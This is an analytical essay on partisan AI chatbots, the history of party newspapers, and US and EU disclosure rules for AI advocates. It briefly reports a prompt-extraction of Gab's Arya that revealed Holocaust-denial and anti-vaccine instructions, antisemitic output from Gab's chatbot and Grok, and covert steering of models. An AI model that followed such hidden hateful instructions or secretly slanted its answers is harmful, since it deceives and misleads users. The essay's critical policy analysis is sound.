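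Some evidence suggests that disagreement drives users away. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot argued against their view of basic income were less willing to keep using it. But when researchers showed Americans several answers, those of every party preferred the unslanted ones. People also sort themselves by news source less than one might expect. *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, found that American audiences for online news were more divided by ideology than those for most offline news, but much less divided than people's circles of neighbours, colleagues and relatives.

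Some voters in 2026 asked a general-purpose chatbot for help. The New Republic (2026) describes a Californian Democrat who uploaded a ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted the voter's values, and finished in half an hour. A man in Baltimore spent one hour on his ballot with Claude's help, compared with about 20 hours researching his previous one.

Neither of them had chosen a partisan chatbot, but a general-purpose one can still divide its audience if it gives different people different answers. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT found small differences of this sort when the chatbot could remember its users. Separate audiences could therefore form without anyone switching apps, though the evidence so far doesn't show how often audiences separate this way or by choosing different apps.

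### Newspapers that advertised their party

Americans once got most of their news from newspapers that openly advocated for a party. *AI's Political Architecture* cites Gentzkow and two other economists, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, who found that early newspapers were "little more than public relations tools funded by politicians". Even in 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party.

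In the 20th century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, newspapers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology, without the government ordering them to. Competition can therefore push the media toward neutrality as well as away from it, presumably because a paper that alienates half a city's readers loses half its potential audience.

From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views on them, partly because frequencies were limited. Critics said stations avoided such issues for fear of having to give airtime to everyone with an opinion. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing that Americans now had an enormous variety of news sources. Cable news, talk radio and later the internet brought partisan news back.

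The repeal can't be the whole explanation. The doctrine applied to stations with broadcasting licences, which cable channels didn't need, so partisan cable news could have appeared anyway.

Chatbots differ from party newspapers in several ways. A reader in 1870 usually knew a newspaper's party because the paper advertised it. Everyone who bought the paper read the same words, so a rival editor could quote them and reply the next morning. A chatbot's answers are private and may differ from one user to the next, so they are hard for an opponent to rebut.

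*AI's Political Architecture*, by Andrew Hall, adds that people treat AI as an adviser rather than a broadcaster, which may make them more open to its political cues. They also can't easily see the assumptions behind its answers. And AI increasingly acts on its users' behalf. An AI agent could write and send an objection to the congestion charge, while an editor could only urge readers to do so.

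Hall thinks it is still unclear whether many models will compete on ideology or a few large ones will be designed to look neutral. Social media platforms have done some of both. Meta tried for a time to be neutral, while Truth Social caters to Donald Trump's supporters and Bluesky has attracted the progressive left.

### Partisan chatbots today

Arya, the default chatbot of the far-right social network Gab, is one of the chatbots closest to a party newspaper. According to the campaign group Blue Square Alliance, Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, has promoted it as the only model that consistently tests as right-wing on the political compass, a popular online quiz. Enoch is another chatbot aimed at the right. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) reports that such chatbots have described protests as political violence while playing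 down the actions of violent right-wing groups.

Users who know which side Arya takes still know little about its instructions. In early 2024, someone got Arya to reveal its instructions, which included believing that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and opposing vaccines, as Gilbert reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. Gab may have changed them, but Blue Square Alliance found no public information about how the company trained or moderated its AI. A conservative who chose Arya for its views on tax would have had no warning about the Holocaust denial. An open advocate therefore needs to publish its instructions as well as its side.

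A debate between two opposed AIs isn't necessarily worth hearing. In July 2025, Gab's chatbot posted antisemitic conspiracy theories on X. According to an analysis in The Jerusalem Post, it embraced the "Great Replacement" myth, which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants. When a user set Grok to debate Gab's chatbot, the analysis called the exchange "especially grotesque".

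Grok is harder to classify because Elon Musk has promised to make it politically neutral, but many people consider it conservative. In July 2025, its maker, xAI, changed its standing instructions so that it would assume some information from the media was biased. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. Hall mentions that hasty changes by the company also led Grok to adopt the name "MechaHitler".

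Political reputation is a poor guide to what these chatbots argue. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones in the Washington Post's test. An organiser who wanted a conservative case against the charge would do better to give any capable model clear instructions than to rely on a partisan brand.

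### What an open advocate would have to do

Four sets of rules and proposals are relevant to open advocates. None was written for a citizens' assembly or governs an English council, so the discussion below assumes a similar assembly in Ohio or Lyon instead.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it means for an open advocate |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order and procurement guidance (2025) | Federal agencies that buy language models | Probably acceptable if users ask for its side or can readily see it |
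| Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement (July 2026) | Companies that market AI in the United States | Probably not deceptive if it keeps its aim clearly in view |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act (applicable since August 2026) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | It must tell users that it is an AI, but not which side it is on |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertising | No duty, because the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots |

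*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

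That exception seems to allow open advocates. A user who asks for the case against a charge has prompted a one-sided answer, and an advocate that shows its side on the screen has arguably made its judgments readily accessible. A hidden advocate would meet neither condition. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so an open advocate could take a side but couldn't invent evidence for it.

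The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. But under the procurement guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), vendors disclose information mainly to the agency buying the model. Agencies must ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation on the model, resources for users and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and bias test results, especially if the public will use the model. An official could therefore read an advocate's instructions without the people talking to it ever seeing them.

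Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance covers only federal agencies, so an Ohio city could ignore it, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a contract clause to put the two principles into practice. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June revision, which was open for comment until 3 August. The clause would apply only when a model processes government data. It would give separate duties to the company that develops a model and the company that adapts it through a system prompt. This separation is useful for AI advocates because one company may train the model and another may tell it which side to take.

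The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has proposed a policy that would reach well beyond government purchases. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies existing law on deceptive business practices to AI. As the law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what that consumer does about a product. The FTC argues that people expect AI systems to aim for the truth, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, for example to make a profit or shape public opinion, is likely to deceive them.

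A company could avoid this by being honest about its model's aims. The draft, in an extract reposted by Compliance Alliance (2026), also requires the company to make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of the ones consumers would expect. Reed Smith reads the draft as calling for repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure. One announcement on the first morning might not be enough for an advocate that members consult all weekend, but a permanent banner reading "I argue against the charge" probably would be.

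A balanced assistant could be at more legal risk than an open advocate. If a developer trained it to give both sides equal space even when the evidence favoured one, and didn't disclose this, a regulator could argue that the developer had steered it away from accuracy. The draft's reasoning seems to cover this case, though the draft isn't aimed at it.

The proposal was not yet policy when comments closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists it as in consultation, with the FTC processing the comments. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that the agency didn't say whether or when it would issue a final version. Even a final statement would carry limited weight, because policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance,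 according to *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) by the law firm BCLP.

The assembly in Lyon would have to follow Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to ensure people know they are talking to an AI. An AI advocate could meet this requirement without revealing which side it is on. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, this kind of label barely reduced persuasion.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think Regulation 2024/900 would be a better model for rules on persuasive AI. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic behind the targeting. Under similar rules for AI advocates, members would learn that the traders' association was paying for the advocate, and whether its argument had been adapted using information about them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr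 also want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Free speech and mandatory neutrality

Many groups that commented on the FTC's proposal objected on free-speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.) Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police "ideological" speech.

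Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, bases the objection on Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the court held that the First Amendment fully protects video games, because its protection doesn't vary when a new medium appears. If a chatbot's answers are also speech, choosing what it emphasises is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's. Fentonmiller also complains that the FTC doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

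The reply is that the law has long stopped companies from misleading customers about what they are selling. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) criticises parts of the draft but agrees that it addresses a real problem. People who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from those users would reasonably expect. On this view, Gab can sell a right-wing chatbot as long as it doesn't present it as neutral.

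The two sides disagree most about what counts as a misleading claim. If a company advertises a chatbot as neutral but secretly tells it to support the charge, a regulator can compare the advertisement with the instructions without deciding whether the charge is a good idea. But the draft goes beyond explicit promises and, in a passage quoted by the think tank TechFreedom (2026), treats truth and accuracy as implicit in many requests to AI systems. To enforce that, the FTC would sometimes have to decide which answer was accurate and which was an ideological distortion, and this is the power its critics fear.

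A rule that made advocates disclose their side and instructions would mostly avoid this problem, because no official would have to define neutrality. It would still compel companies to say something, and it would miss any slant that came from training rather than instructions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees free-speech problems in state AI laws too, and urges the FTC to use its own powers with restraint.

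The procurement rules raise a different version of the objection. A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what others say, and the executive order says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its coalition partners argue that the proposed contract clause leaves "ideological neutrality" undefined and lets the government test models with its own benchmarks. Developers might then adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power. The order gives some grounds for this worry because its neutrality principle names only diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, though the revised contract clause drops that example.

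### Appointing advocates for a public forum

These rules give little guidance on how a public body should choose its advocates. In the congestion charge example, the council wants the revenue, so it shouldn't appoint its own opponent. An independent organiser could instead invite groups on each side to apply, and let the group chosen for each side write its advocate's instructions. The Electoral Commission has a similar role in British referendums, where it can designate a lead campaign for each answer, as it did with Vote Leave and Britain Stronger in Europe in 2016. Having the groups write the instructions would also partly meet Mill's demand for arguments from people who believe them, because real traders would decide what the AI said on their behalf.

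The choice of positions may matter more than the choice of advocates. If the organisers allow only "for" and "against", nobody will argue for bus lanes instead. They could let any six members sponsor an advocate, provided each member sponsors only one. With 53 members, that would allow at most eight advocates, who would need two hours if each spoke for 15 minutes. Requiring more sponsors for each advocate would save time but shut out more minority views.

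A sponsorship rule would still fail the nurse if five other members didn't support her position. The organisers could reserve one place for an interest that no group represents, choosing that interest from the reasons members list before they hear any AI. They also need grounds for refusing a position, or they might have to provide an advocate for something like Arya's Holocaust denial. They could refuse only positions that depend on a claim the evidence has clearly disproved, publish the reason for each refusal and let members overturn the decision. This would give the organisers a little of the power that worries the FTC's critics, but over one event instead of a whole market.

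Running the AI models should be cheap, so the main costs will be research and the time of the people who write the briefs. Giving both sides the same model won't make the contest equal if the traders can pay for a survey of shop takings and the night-shift workers can't pay for anything. The organisers could give each advocate the same research budget from public funds. If they let outside groups add money, they should tell members who paid and how much, much as the EU requires for political advertising.

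They also have to decide what to pay advocates for. Paying an advocate for winning encourages it to look for evidence, but also to make evidence up. A flat fee with a penalty for false claims would reduce the temptation to cheat, but would give the research team less reason to keep looking for evidence.

The fact-checker who decides which claims are false should be independent of the council as well as the advocates, given Oxford's faulty footfall figures. An AI could do the first checks, preferably using a different model from the advocates so that it is less likely to share their mistakes, but a person should make the final ruling. The checker should rule only on claims that evidence can settle, such as whether a night bus exists, and leave the members to decide whether £5 is a fair price.

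Checks before the first session would catch errors in the prepared arguments, but advocates will also make new claims when members question them. The organisers should therefore record every conversation, remove members' personal details, and publish the transcripts with the advocates' instructions. Opponents could then quote and answer what an advocate had said in private, as rival editors did in 1870.
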